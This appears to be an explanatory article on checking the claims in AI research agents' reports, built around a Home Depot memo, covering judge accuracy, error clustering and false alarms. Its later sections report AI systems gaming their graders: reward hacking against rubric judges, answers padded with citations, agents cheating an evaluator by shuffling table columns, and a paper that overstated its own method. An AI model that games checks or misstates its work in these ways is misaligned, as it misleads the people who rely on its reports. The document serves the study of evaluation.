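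This is good evidence against blind deference in the first audit. It is weaker evidence for the later rounds, because copying a stronger agent would also have raised the score. The experts also saw the same claims in each round, so some of the improvement may come from looking again. Huang and colleagues report no comparison group that took a second look without an agent.

The table's last row points to a more basic limitation. The protocol sends the auditor only the cases where the expert and the agent disagree, so an error they share stays in the benchmark.

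Auditors may also defer more easily when they know the subject less well. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that near-experts deferred to a model's answer significantly more often than deep experts, who tended to regard the differences as subjective. LLM judges' ratings of reports were also closer to near-experts' ratings than to deep experts'. An analyst who covers retailers would therefore be a better auditor for the Home Depot memo than someone with general financial training.

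A second objection is that the benchmark's labels may drift towards the judgments of the verifiers that challenge them. An audit can raise a challenger's score but not lower it, because an accepted challenge turns a wrong answer into a right one and a rejected challenge changes nothing. If a verifier disagrees with 15 labels out of 100 and six of its challenges are accepted, its score rises from 85% to 91%. DeepFact-Eval had this opportunity, but SAFE and GPT-Researcher did not because they were never challengers.

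Huang and colleagues propose continuing to monitor the benchmark with hidden known-answer checks and having experts re-audit it once updates have changed more than 5% of its verdicts. Each version has a changelog, and researchers should compare verifiers only on the same version. These measures would expose many problems, but the known-answer checks need a better balance. Because 84% of them are planted errors, a benchmark that drifted towards rejecting everything would still do well on them.

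Auditing every dispute may not be necessary. In a replay of the study, auditing a random three quarters of the disputes in each round gave a final accuracy of 89.5%, and auditing half gave 85.3%. Requiring a human and an agent to agree before changing a label raised accuracy slightly in the second audit round and lowered it slightly in the third.

The researchers also tested agents as auditors, since they plan to use agents for most future updates. Each of the three agents first labelled the known-answer checks alone, then judged between its own answers and another agent's. In every pairing, the result was more accurate than the audited agent alone. It made little difference whether the stronger agent audited the weaker or the reverse, so the evidence the agents had found seems to have mattered more than the auditor's skill. But two of the agents used GPT-4.1, the third used GPT-5, and two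 shared the DeepFact-Eval design. Agents this similar are likely to share some errors, which they wouldn't find by auditing each other.

### Which errors judges catch

*Time to REFLECT* uses planted errors to test LLM judges on an agent's whole process as well as its report. The researchers took records of agents' research and had a language model introduce one error at a chosen step or passage, leaving everything else unchanged. Two annotators confirmed that each altered version contained the intended error and that the original did not. This produced 472 pairs. A judge scored the two versions separately and succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score.

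The researchers tested 14 judges. GPT-5.3-Codex had the best overall results for tool use and reports.

| Where the error was | Type of error | Pairs | GPT-5.3-Codex | Best of the 14 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Repeating searches without progress | 29 | 37.9% | 48.3% |
| Reasoning | Summarising results without noticing gaps | 40 | 30.0% | 57.5% |
| Reasoning | Omitting or inventing evidence | 71 | 19.7% | 38.0% |
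| Tool use | Choosing the wrong tool | 11 | 63.6% | 90.9% |
| Tool use | Dropped conditions, wrong search terms or irrelevant results | 67 | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| Tool use | Wrong citations or facts that no retrieved source contains | 54 | 46.3% | 51.9% |
| Report | Missing or off-topic content | 58 | 39.7% | 43.1% |
| Report | Wrong citations, missing evidence or false facts | 83 | 51.8% | 51.8% |
| Report | Poor writing | 30 | 43.3% | 50.0% |
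| Report | Contradictions or poor structure | 29 | 55.2% | 65.5% |

No judge did well overall. The open model GPT-OSS-120B had the best score for reasoning (45.7%), and GPT-5.3-Codex had the best scores for tool use (54.5%) and reports (47.5%). Judges were worst at noticing omitted or invented evidence in an agent's reasoning, and such errors could easily affect an investment memo. If an agent read about weak kitchen sales and left them out, most judges would probably give its work the same score or a higher one. The best score for spotting a wrong tool was much higher, but it is based on only 11 pairs.

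These percentages can understate or overstate how many errors a judge detects. Judges gave whole-number scores for each criterion, and a tie counts as a failure, so a judge could detect a small flaw but fail because it didn't lower its score. Sometimes keeping the same score would be reasonable. One planted error changed "admits" to "admit" in a long answer about mathematics, and few readers would mark down the whole answer for that. But a judge that gave precise scores at random would rarely produce a tie and would succeed about half the time. The accuracy figures also don't separate ties from cases in which the judge scored the damaged version higher, so accuracy near 50% doesn't show that a judge detected half the errors.

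Judges did better when they assessed the altered step or passage on its own. With a scoring rubric, accuracy on reports rose from 38.0% to 55.3% for GPT-5.4 and from 32.5% to 56.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Judging the whole record worked better for shallow reflection and off-topic content, which may be noticeable only in context. An investor could therefore have a judge assess each section of the memo and then the whole document. But because the investor won't know where the errors are, the judge must check every section, and each check could raise a false alarm.

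The tested judges include Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 but not Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

### Testing a checker before using it

An investor or firm that plans to use a checker regularly can test it by planting errors in old memos. Someone first verifies the memos' claims carefully, then alters some of them to resemble agents' real mistakes, for example by changing the quarter, replacing "comparable sales" with "total sales", or removing the condition from a forecast. The altered claims need no second checker to label them, because the person who altered them knows they are wrong. The method works less well for judgements such as whether the shares are cheap, because nobody can be sure that the altered version is wrong.

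The altered claims should look like the unaltered ones. *judging by the cover* found that a classifier could often tell correct answers from false ones in test sets by their surface features alone. On HaluEval QA, a test of whether models recognise invented answers, the classifier scored 0.973 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, mainly because the answers differed in length. If every altered claim in a memo is shorter than the original, a checker might pass the test without opening a source.

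Misses and false alarms need separate counts. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) does this when eight models check one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Suppose a firm tests its checker on 40 planted errors and 40 correct claims, and the checker flags 30 of the errors and 6 of the correct claims:

miss rate = 10/40 = 25%

false-alarm rate = 6/40 = 15%

balanced accuracy = (75% + 85%) / 2 = 80%

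Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of errors a checker catches and the share of correct claims it accepts. A checker that gives every claim the same label scores 50% however many errors the test contains, so this measure avoids the problem with the experts' 60.8%. Testers should count abstentions separately, because a checker could otherwise avoid mistakes by rarely giving a verdict. Small tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a checker catches 30 of 40 errors, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%.

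The judge should come from a different developer than the agent, because models tend to favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Neither hiding which model wrote each answer nor removing the rubric did much to reduce the bias. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found that four judges of customer service conversations all gave their largest advantage to models from their own family, although GPT-5's bias was much smaller than the others'.

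The effect is not universal. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that judges from the Gemma and Llama families favoured their smaller relatives by about 4 and 3 percentage points, while a Qwen judge was about 3 points harsher on its own family than other judges were. These studies also measured which answers judges preferred, not how well they caught false claims. Still, switching to a judge from another developer takes little effort. It doesn't guarantee independence, because earlier work cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges can favour models that behave similarly to them. The firm should therefore run the planted-error test on each judge it is considering.

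Planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than the ones agents make naturally, so the firm also needs experts to label a sample of real claims. The sample must include claims the checker accepted, because any errors it missed will be among them. Experts should record their own labels before seeing the checker's. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators saw an LLM judge's scores and reasoning and marked 97.5% of them reasonable rather than unreasonable, but people may approve a plausible score they wouldn't have given themselves. After labelling independently, the experts can audit their disagreements with the checker, as in Audit-then-Score.

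This work is expensive. Haque and colleagues found that grading a single investment report took each annotator tens of hours, so most firms will have to rely on small samples. It is still risky to borrow a checker's error rates from another setting. Those rates are needed to estimate how many claims in a new batch of memos are wrong:

share wrong = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of errors caught − false-alarm rate)

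If the firm's checker flags 24% of the claims, the estimate is (0.24 − 0.15) / (0.75 − 0.15), or 15%. But if its false-alarm rate on the new memos is 20% rather than 15%, the estimate falls to about 7%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) shows how large this problem can be. It used LLM judges to estimate the share of wrong labels in part of an image benchmark. Correcting the results with error rates from other sets of images gave estimates from 42% to 87%, while using error rates measured against human labels gave 48%. The firm should therefore remeasure its checker's error rates when it changes the judge or the research agent, or starts covering a different kind of company.

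## From checked claims to a verdict on the whole report

A checker gives the investor about fifty separate verdicts on the claims in the Home Depot memo, and some of those verdicts are wrong. The investor has to use them to decide whether to rely on the memo as a whole, send it back or read it closely. A high share of correct claims isn't enough to decide this, because a single wrong claim can undermine the memo's argument and the investor doesn't know which claim it is.

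Luo and colleagues measured how often this happens in 1,440 memos covering 12 quarters for each company. A program split the memos into 77,272 claims, compared the claims with the official documents and labeled each one verified, partially verified, unverified, refuted or not applicable. "Refuted" means that the documents directly contradict the claim, and "not applicable" covers opinions and disclaimers. A memo is contaminated if it contains at least one refuted claim. Depending on the agent, the program labeled only 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims refuted, but 36.94% to 41.11% of the memos were contaminated.

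A more expensive agent did not avoid the problem. Luo and colleagues estimate that 360 memos cost $543 with Codex and $16 with Qwen, but contamination rates across the four agents differed by at most about four percentage points. With 360 memos per agent, that gap could be due to chance.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose each claim is wrong with probability p, and one claim's being wrong makes no other claim more likely to be wrong. Each claim is then right with probability 1 − p, and all n claims in a memo are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one error is

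P(contaminated) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Codex's memos contained 63.2 claims on average, and 1.77% of those claims were refuted, so the formula gives 1 − 0.9823^63.2, or about 68%. Claude's memos contained fewer claims and had a lower error rate.

| Agent | Claims per memo | Contamination the formula predicts | Contamination observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63.2 | 68% | 36.94% |
| Claude | 49.8 | 47% | 40.56% |

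Of the four agents, Codex had the highest error rate per claim but the lowest share of contaminated memos, so an investor's ranking of it would depend on whether they compared agents by claim accuracy or by the share of clean memos.

By the same formula, an agent could get only about one claim in a thousand wrong if 95% of its 50-claim memos were to contain no errors.

### Errors come in clusters

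The predictions are too high because errors are not independent. In the Home Depot memo, the program refuted 7 of 47 claims. Three of the seven are claims that the company did not disclose comparable sales growth, two are claims that it did not disclose sales inside and outside the United States, and two give the same figure for sales per square foot. At Codex's error rate, independent errors would produce seven or more refuted claims in about one in 50,000 memos of this length.

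Across all its memos, Codex falsely stated 132 times that a company had not disclosed something. The instructions may have encouraged this, because Luo and colleagues told the agents to say explicitly when information was not disclosed instead of inferring it. That discourages invented figures, but an agent that overlooks a figure will then report it as undisclosed, and may repeat the error in the table, the discussion and the conclusion.

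The size of the clusters follows roughly from the published rates. Codex averaged 63.2 × 0.0177, or 1.12, refuted claims per memo. If independent mistakes caused them, with an average of m mistakes per memo, then

1 − e^(−m) = 0.3694, so m ≈ 0.46

and each mistake spoiled about 1.12 / 0.46, or 2.4, claims. The same calculation for Claude gives about 1.2. Repetition need not be the whole explanation, since errors would also bunch together if some companies' documents were harder to read than others'.

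In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in medicine. They audited 565 notes that three commercial AI products had written from the same 142 consultations. Their system confirmed 618 errors, slightly more than one per note. If the errors were independent, about two thirds of the notes would have at least one, but only 31.3% did. Some of the 618 were duplicates, because twelve separate searches could each report the same error, and a model grouped them into about 265 distinct errors. Counting documents with at least one error avoids this problem, because duplicates don't change that count.

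Because errors cluster, a reviewer who confirms one error in a memo has reason to look for more. For example, a reviewer who corrects the comparable sales figure in the table should search the rest of the memo for the same mistake.

### Errors that the program accepted

Human reviewers confirmed 188 of 200 "refuted" labels, so a few of the memos counted as contaminated are probably clean. Luo and colleagues also describe an audit of the "verified" labels, but the paper's first version, dated 4 November 2026, has placeholders instead of the results. It therefore doesn't show how often the program accepted a false claim, and the true contamination rate could be well above 40%.

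The program did miss errors, including one in the Home Depot memo. The memo's table lists operating cash flow of $19.8 billion beside sales of $39.7 billion for the quarter, and the program labelled the cash flow figure "verified". According to the results that Home Depot (2026) published a year later, $19.8 billion was the cash flow for the whole fiscal year.

The memo's section on the latest quarter also gives sales of $52.8 billion for building materials, which is more than the company's total for the quarter. This is probably an annual figure too. The program labelled the claim partially verified because it checked each claim separately. Comparing the memo's claims with one another would have exposed the contradiction.

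Some labels are also inconsistent. The program labeled the figure for sales per square foot "refuted" twice in the text but "partially verified" in the table. It correctly refuted the statement about comparable sales, but its record lists net sales as the measure it found. A program that treats net sales as comparable sales would also refute a true statement that a company doesn't disclose comparable sales.

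An audit from another field gives some idea of what the missing results might look like. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted and found that five were wrong. After adjusting for how the sample was chosen, the study estimates an error rate of 3.2% among all accepted claims, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%. If that rate applied to the 14 verified claims in the Home Depot memo, and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one was false would be 37%.

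The errors that checking misses may also be the more dangerous ones. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a language model searched documents for planted errors and found 9 of 12 absurd insertions but only 6 of 12 changes that reversed a statement's meaning. These samples are tiny, but an investor reading without help would probably notice an absurd sentence more easily than a reversed one.

A contamination rate also depends on the checker's standard. Fox and colleagues had the same model review 1,295 possible errors twice, and it confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The share of sampled notes with at least one confirmed error ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard. The strict standard missed real problems. A physician reviewed nine important candidates rejected under it and judged all nine to be genuine failures. The Home Depot memo has 7 problem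 claims if only refuted claims count, 11 with the unverified ones and 22 with the partially verified ones.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a memo has 50 claims, one of them wrong, and a verifier that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound claims. On average it raises

0.90 × 1 = 0.9 true flags

0.05 × 49 = 2.45 false alarms

so only 0.9 / 3.35, or about 27%, of its flags are right. The verifier is fairly accurate, but sound claims outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. The next table compares it with three others on the same memo. The last has the error rates from the firm's test in the previous section.

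| Errors caught | Sound claims flagged | True flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 0.90 | 2.45 | 27% |
| 99% | 5% | 0.99 | 2.45 | 29% |
| 90% | 1% | 0.90 | 0.49 | 65% |
| 75% | 15% | 0.75 | 7.35 | 9% |

Catching more errors hardly changes the share of flags that are right, while cutting false alarms changes it a great deal.

Errors are about this rare in some real documents. *PremiseCheck* (2026) found factual errors in 4.8% of the comments in peer reviews of language-processing papers and 2.5% of those in natural-science reviews. False alarms can be much more common than 5%. *FACTWASH* (2026) tested an automatic gate on sentences from news summaries, and the gate blocked 37.5% of the sentences that all three human annotators considered clean. The gate looks for rewrites that turn hearsay into fact, and the test was partly unfair because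 a summary can reasonably drop "according to" a news agency. With a 37.5% false-alarm rate, a checker would raise about 18 false alarms on a 50-claim memo with one error.

False alarms make it unwise to reject every memo that has a flag. If a verifier wrongly flags 5% of sound claims, and its mistakes are independent, a memo with 50 sound claims would pass only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of the time. For 90% of such memos to pass, the verifier could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of sound claims.

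Flags are more useful for choosing which claims a reviewer should read. The verifier in the example raises about three flags per memo. At three minutes per flag, the review takes about ten minutes, compared with two and a half hours for checking every claim. There is still a 10% chance that the one error stays in the memo.

This works only while the reviewer can keep up. According to an opinion column in the Observer, Google paused most new submissions to its open-source bug bounty programme on 1 October 2026, after a surge of automated reports. Most of the reports were invalid, and engineers were spending their days sorting them instead of fixing flaws.

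### Deciding what a person must read

The reviewer should first check the claims that the investment view depends on. The Home Depot memo opens with sales growth of 14.1% and calls its view "constructive". The growth figure is correct, but the quarter had 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Home Depot says the extra week added about $2.5 billion, roughly half of the $4.9 billion increase. Comparable sales, which would have put the headline growth in perspective, rose only 0.8%, but the memo states incorrectly that this figure does not exist.

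A simple rule combines importance with the chance of error. If q is the probability that a claim is wrong, L the loss if the error stays in the memo and c the cost of checking, a person should read the claim when

q × L > c

Suppose three minutes of an analyst's time cost $5. The verifier in the earlier example flags the year Home Depot was founded, where a mistake would cost $10. The expected loss is 27% of $10, or $2.70, so the analyst can skip checking it. The verifier does not flag the comparable sales figure, which lowers the chance of an error to about 0.2%, but a mistake could lead to a bad investment costing $5,000. The expected loss is about $11, so the analyst should still read the source. These dollar amounts are assumptions, and any estimate of L will be rough, but the example shows why a reviewer shouldn't rely on flags alone to decide what to check. If the verifier produces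 a score, the same reasoning supports a lower threshold for flagging important claims.

"Unverified" claims need a different response from refuted ones. The program found no match for the memo's average ticket, the average amount a customer spends per purchase, and labelled it unverified in all three places. The memo's figure of $89.11 matches Home Depot's later release. Deleting the claim would have removed a correct number, and counting it as an error would have made the memo look worse than it was. The right response is to search again and, if an important claim still has no support, to say so in the memo.

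Disagreement between two judges is another good way to find errors among accepted claims. In the cardiology audit, 27.3% of the accepted claims on which the judges disagreed were wrong, compared with 2.2% of claims picked at random. The percentages imply only 11 disputed claims, three of them wrong, so the true difference could be smaller. The second judge had rejected three of the audit's five errors and called a fourth unverifiable. A firm could therefore run a second judge over the accepted claims and have a person check those on which the judges disagree.

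The firm should also keep sampling accepted claims at random. If it reads 300 of them over several months and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%.

An automatic alternative is to delete doubtful claims until the rest are probably all correct. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested a method that does this in four steps:

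1. People or a trusted model label every claim in a set of past answers.
2. A checker gives each claim a score for how likely it is to be true.
3. For each past answer, a program finds the lowest cut-off that would have removed every false claim.
4. The program chooses a cut-off high enough for the desired share of past answers and deletes every claim in a new answer that scores no higher.

With 99 labelled memos and a target of 90%, the program would use the 90th lowest of the 99 cut-offs. The method then guarantees

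P(every remaining claim is correct) ≥ 90%

The guarantee covers the whole document, as the investor wants, and doesn't assume that errors within a memo are independent. It requires new memos to resemble the labelled ones, and the researchers found that it failed when the inputs changed or contained distracting material. At strict settings, the method often deleted so much that the answer was useless. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a similar rule and treats unverifiable claims as false, so it would remove the correct average ticket figure. Deletion also can't supply missing facts. If a filter removed the false statement about comparable sales, the reader would still see the 14.1% growth figure without any warning about it.

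A person therefore still has to make the final decision on a memo that matters. According to Luo and colleagues, Anthropic's published agents for financial work leave every output for human sign-off but have no systematic way to check individual claims. Claim labels could tell the person signing where to look:

| Claim in the Home Depot memo | Program's label | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
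| The company did not disclose comparable sales growth | Refuted | Hold the memo, correct every mention and reconsider the view |
| Average ticket was $89.11 | Unverified | Look it up and keep it |
| Operating cash flow was $19.8 billion | Verified | Read the source because the figure is important, then label it as a full-year figure |
| The view is constructive | Not applicable | Judge whether the corrected facts support it |

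Luo and colleagues suggest releasing a memo once no refuted claims remain, or once the remaining problems are too minor to matter, and sending any other memo to a person. They haven't tested this rule. Given the program's labels, the rule would release the Home Depot memo even though it gives the wrong period for cash flow and nobody has examined its conclusion. A firm that adopts the rule should therefore also require a person to read the most important verified figures and the investment view.

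## Using the verifier while the agent works

A verifier that runs before the Home Depot memo is finished can change what the agent writes, whereas a person who reviews the finished memo can only correct it or send it back. Developers use such a verifier to give the agent feedback for revising a draft, choose among several drafts, or supply the reward in training, as with the single-query rewards described earlier.

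In revision, false alarms do more harm than they do in a review by a person, where each one costs a few minutes. The agent may respond to a false alarm by replacing a correct claim with a wrong one. Suppose a memo has 45 correct claims and 5 wrong ones, and the verifier catches 75% of errors and flags 15% of correct claims, as in the firm's test above. Suppose also that the agent repairs half of the wrong claims flagged and spoils a quarter of the correct ones. One round then gives

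repaired = 5 × 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 1.9

spoiled = 45 × 0.15 × 0.25 ≈ 1.7

so the memo hardly improves. A verifier used this way needs few false alarms, or reasons clear enough for the agent to recognise a bad objection.

For selection, the verifier only has to rank drafts of the same memo correctly. It can be too generous, provided it is equally generous to every draft. However, the winning draft's score will usually overstate its quality, because a lucky error by the judge helps a draft win. If the quality of three drafts varies with standard deviation σ_q and the judge's errors with σ_e, and both follow independent normal distributions, picking the top score gives on average

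rise in score = 0.85 × √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

rise in quality = 0.85 × σ_q² / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

When the two deviations are equal, only half of the apparent gain is real. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports such a gain for a Google system that writes computer science papers. An automated reviewer gave the system's papers an average of 4.5 out of 10, and 6.6 when the researchers kept only the strongest of three papers for each task. The same reviewer supplied the ratings in both cases, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

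Training is the most demanding use of a verifier. A model in training produces many thousands of answers, and any credit the verifier gives by mistake reinforces bad behavior. The verifier therefore has to be accurate even on answers that training has pushed towards the verifier's weaknesses, and testing it on ordinary answers can't show whether it is.

### DeepVerifier

Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, chose revision over selection because an agent that repeats a task tends to repeat its mistakes. Their verifier, DeepVerifier, looks for mistakes that research agents are known to make. To find these, they ran an agent on 90 web research tasks, and two annotators compared the failed runs with human solutions. The annotators recorded 555 errors, about a dozen per failed run, and sorted them into five categories with thirteen sub-categories:

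- Finding sources, the largest category, includes consulting the wrong evidence and relying on generic searches.
- Reasoning, the next largest, includes premature conclusions, misread evidence and overconfident claims.
- Problem understanding covers misread tasks.
- Action errors cover mistakes in carrying out a step.
- The last category covers runs that reached the step limit.

DeepVerifier then checks an answer as follows:

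1. A language model summarises each step of the agent's run, listing the sources visited and what the agent took from them. The full records average 8.2 million tokens, too long for a model to read at once.
2. It compares the summary with the failure categories and notes suspicious behaviour.
3. It writes up to three follow-up questions that outside evidence can answer.
4. A second agent searches for the answers.
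5. A judge scores the original answer from 1 (entirely incorrect) to 4 (entirely correct). A score of 1 or 2 sends the agent back with instructions for another attempt.

In the original Home Depot memo, the suspicious behaviour would be the claim that comparable sales were undisclosed. A good follow-up question would be, "Does the quarter's earnings release include the figure?"

Wan and colleagues compared DeepVerifier with two simpler judges on 90 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages. F1 here is the harmonic mean of precision and recall in rejecting wrong answers.

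| Judge | Wrong answers rejected, of 42 | Correct answers rejected, of 48 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without follow-up searches | 6 | 0 | 25.0% |
| Agent that checks without targeted questions | 20 | 3 | 61.5% |
| DeepVerifier | 30 | 10 | 73.2% |

The gain in F1 is therefore about 12 to 48 percentage points. The agent without targeted questions tended to redo the whole task and repeat the original mistakes. DeepVerifier caught more errors but also rejected about a fifth of the correct answers. Its verdicts were right on 68 questions in total, only three more than the simpler agent's.

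Early rounds of revision corrected many wrong answers, but the verifier kept rejecting correct ones, and the agent sometimes made them worse. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accuracy on all of GAIA rose from about 52% to a peak of 60% around the fourth round, then slipped to 59% after ten. On the questions that need web browsing, the gain after ten rounds was 11 points. The paper's headline gain of 8 to 11 points comes from these GAIA results, although its abstract also applies the range to XBench-DeepSearch, a Chinese search benchmark. Accuracy there went from 41% to 47% in two rounds, fell back to 41% in the third and ended at 44%. An investor has no answer key to identify the best round, so the final gains are a fairer guide than the peaks.

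All these questions have checkable answers. Wan and colleagues say their method extends naturally to reports, but don't test this. One difficulty is that the loop stops when the judge gives a score of 3, "mostly correct". A memo with 49 correct claims and one false claim about comparable sales could reasonably get that score.

### Science One

Meng and colleagues' system offers some evidence on longer documents, because it runs experiments and writes complete papers about them. Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, explain that the system collects the raw results of its experiments in a read-only record, so the writing stage can't alter them. The rest of the process goes as follows:

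1. The writer prepares an outline in which every factual claim carries a tag pointing to a particular item in the workspace, such as a line in a log, a score or a reference.
2. A program confirms that the tagged items exist and that the main score belongs to the chosen solution.
3. A critic looks for contradictions, overclaims and missing comparisons, and the system revises the outline until it stops improving.
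4. The writer turns the outline into a paper.
5. A claim verifier checks the draft again, comparing numbers with logs and citations with the abstracts of the cited papers.
6. A language model rewrites the sentences that failed, restating claims that go beyond their evidence more conservatively.

In the Home Depot memo, "the recovery has begun" would carry a tag pointing to the earnings release. Because the release supports only a claim about one quarter's growth, the system might restate the sentence as "comparable sales rose 0.8% in the quarter".

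The check in the second step prevents a mistake that another system, AI Scientist-v2, made. One of its papers reported a score of 25.39, but the submitted program scored 22.79. The higher score was real but came from a different version of the program. In four of its papers, the writer had picked a score from the wrong stage of the experiments.

Meng and colleagues audited 15 papers from Science One and 15 from each of four other systems. They reproduced all 12 Science One scores that they could re-run, all 337 of its references existed, and 14 of its 15 method descriptions matched the code. The claim verifier doesn't fully explain these results. AI Scientist-v2 also had no invented references because, like Science One, it takes them from a database, while the two systems that relied on the model's memory invented 9% and 21% of theirs. Meng and colleagues also adapted the rival systems to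 these tasks, so the comparison may favour Science One, their own system.

A separate check passed 627 of 639 numbers, and most of the 12 failures were false alarms. But the check allows a 5% difference, so a memo could misstate Home Depot's quarterly sales of $39.7 billion by almost $2 billion. It also compares each number with a log line the writer chose, so a genuine number from the wrong line could pass.

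The verifier was weaker at checking descriptions. A Science One paper claimed a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but its program was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. Google's later blog post uses the same phrase as an example of what the rival systems got wrong.

### DUET: improving the writer and the grader together

A fixed verifier may become less useful as the agent improves, because the remaining errors are harder to notice. Gao, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *DUET*, therefore improve the agent, which they call the solver, together with its grader. They leave the underlying models unchanged and revise the instructions given to each:

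1. DUET picks a batch of training tasks.
2. The solver attempts them, and the grader gives each result a score and a written critique.
3. A third agent examines the results and revises one set of instructions. It revises the grader's in odd rounds and the solver's in even ones, so that the effect of each change is easier to see.
4. The process stops when neither improves on a separate set of labelled tasks.

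After a warm-up, DUET favours tasks whose scores have recently changed. In round t, a task's priority is

μ + √(c × log(min(t − 1, τ)) / N)

where μ is the average change in its score over the last τ rounds, N is the number of changes observed and c is a small constant. The square root raises the priority of tasks with few recent observations. A task that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 contributes a change of 0.3, while one that always scores 0.9 contributes nothing and comes up less often. DUET also limits the size of most revisions to a few edits, and its instructions to the third agent discourage rules that fit only one task.

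The most relevant of the four tests is the Finance Agent Benchmark, which requires long answers, with web citations, to financial questions. An LLM judge outside the training loop scored the answers. Gao and colleagues tested the grader on 78 pairs of answers in which the worse answer had more citations, a pattern they call "citation theater". Random guessing would score 50%.

| Version, with Claude Opus 4.8 | Answer score | Grader chose the better answer |
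|---|---|---|
| Before DUET | 92.8 | 67.9% |
| After DUET | 96.5 | 75.0% |
| Both sets of instructions revised every round | 95.4 | 70.1% |
| Tasks taken in a fixed order | 95.9 | 62.7% |

The better of two methods with a fixed grader scored 94.4. It reached 95.9 when it used the benchmark's own evaluator for feedback, so most of DUET's advantage came from having a better grader. The grader's improvement seems fragile, though, because the grader ended up worse than it started when the tasks came in a fixed order. Even after DUET, the grader failed to choose the better answer about a quarter of the time.

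The benchmark scores answers on clarity, groundedness, relevance, structure, citations, depth and recency. Gao and colleagues had no human judgments. A score of 96.5 therefore doesn't mean 96.5% of an answer's claims are true.

### When the writer learns to please the judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

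score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias can include a preference for long answers, flattery or assertions that the answer is correct. Training can raise the score by improving quality or by exploiting the bias, which researchers call reward hacking.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured it on medical and science questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with rubric scores from either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more capable models from different developers then checked the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit:

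exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three models reject) / (weight of all new credits)

If a model gains ten equally weighted credits and the three models all reject four of them, the rate is 40%. With the weak verifier, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Before training, this verifier had wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the science criteria, so an error rate measured on ordinary answers can greatly understate the problem in training.

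The stronger verifier kept the rate between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. But the rubric could still mislead. On medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers 86% of the time, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's 78% of the time. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, such as facts and disclaimers, and only 9% to errors and other faults. A memo writer trained on a similar rubric could raise its score by mentioning Lowe's, interest rates and the housing market, even if what it said about them was wrong.

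A better verifier is one remedy, and judges that play no part in training can show when the gains stop being real. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that takes less compute. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's requirements, and training should stop when the gap stops shrinking. In all four main runs, this signal came within 100 training steps of the peak in the three judges' scores. The obvious remedy for faults in the rubric is to give errors more weight, although Mahmoud and colleagues haven't tested it. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric before training by simulating how a model would game it and adding checks for the defects this exposes.

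### Hedged and missing claims

A writer can also satisfy a verifier by making claims too vague to refute. "Comparable sales appear to have changed modestly" is safer than "comparable sales rose 0.8%", but less useful to an investor. Conservative restatement could encourage this vagueness if the system applies it to claims the source fully supports. The remedy is to penalize a memo for leaving out a figure its source gives, as well as for going beyond the source.

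Vague wording can also help exaggerations get past a verifier. Meng and colleagues found that Science One's rejected papers used phrases such as "near-optimal", which the claim verifier didn't fully catch because they contain no number to check. A verifier could require the writer to say how near to optimal the result is, and compared with what.

Dropping a difficult claim is even easier. If a memo has 50 claims and the verifier confirms 45, deleting the other five raises the share of supported claims from 90% to 100%. One of the five might be the comparison with Lowe's, which the agent deleted only because a link was dead. A coverage check would detect the loss if the comparison were on its list of key facts.

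Google's blog post says that Science One restates excessive claims rather than removing them, but its paper says that the system removes those it can't support. Removing a claim is sometimes right, but the reader should be able to see that it was removed. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes XCIENTIST, a system that records its repairs and any requirements it could not meet. The investor could see from a similar list attached to the memo that the agent had tried and failed to compare Home Depot with Lowe's.

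### Shared blind spots

A verifier can't catch an error that it also makes. One of Science One's tasks was to rearrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier work. Three systems, including Science One, independently found the same way to cheat. Their programs shuffled the columns differently in different parts of the table, and the official evaluator missed this because it checked only the numbers of rows and characters. The audit ran an AI judge five times and counted a violation when a majority of the runs agreed. It caught one of the three programs. Two runs flagged the second program and one flagged Science One's, so the published table lists no violations for Science One.

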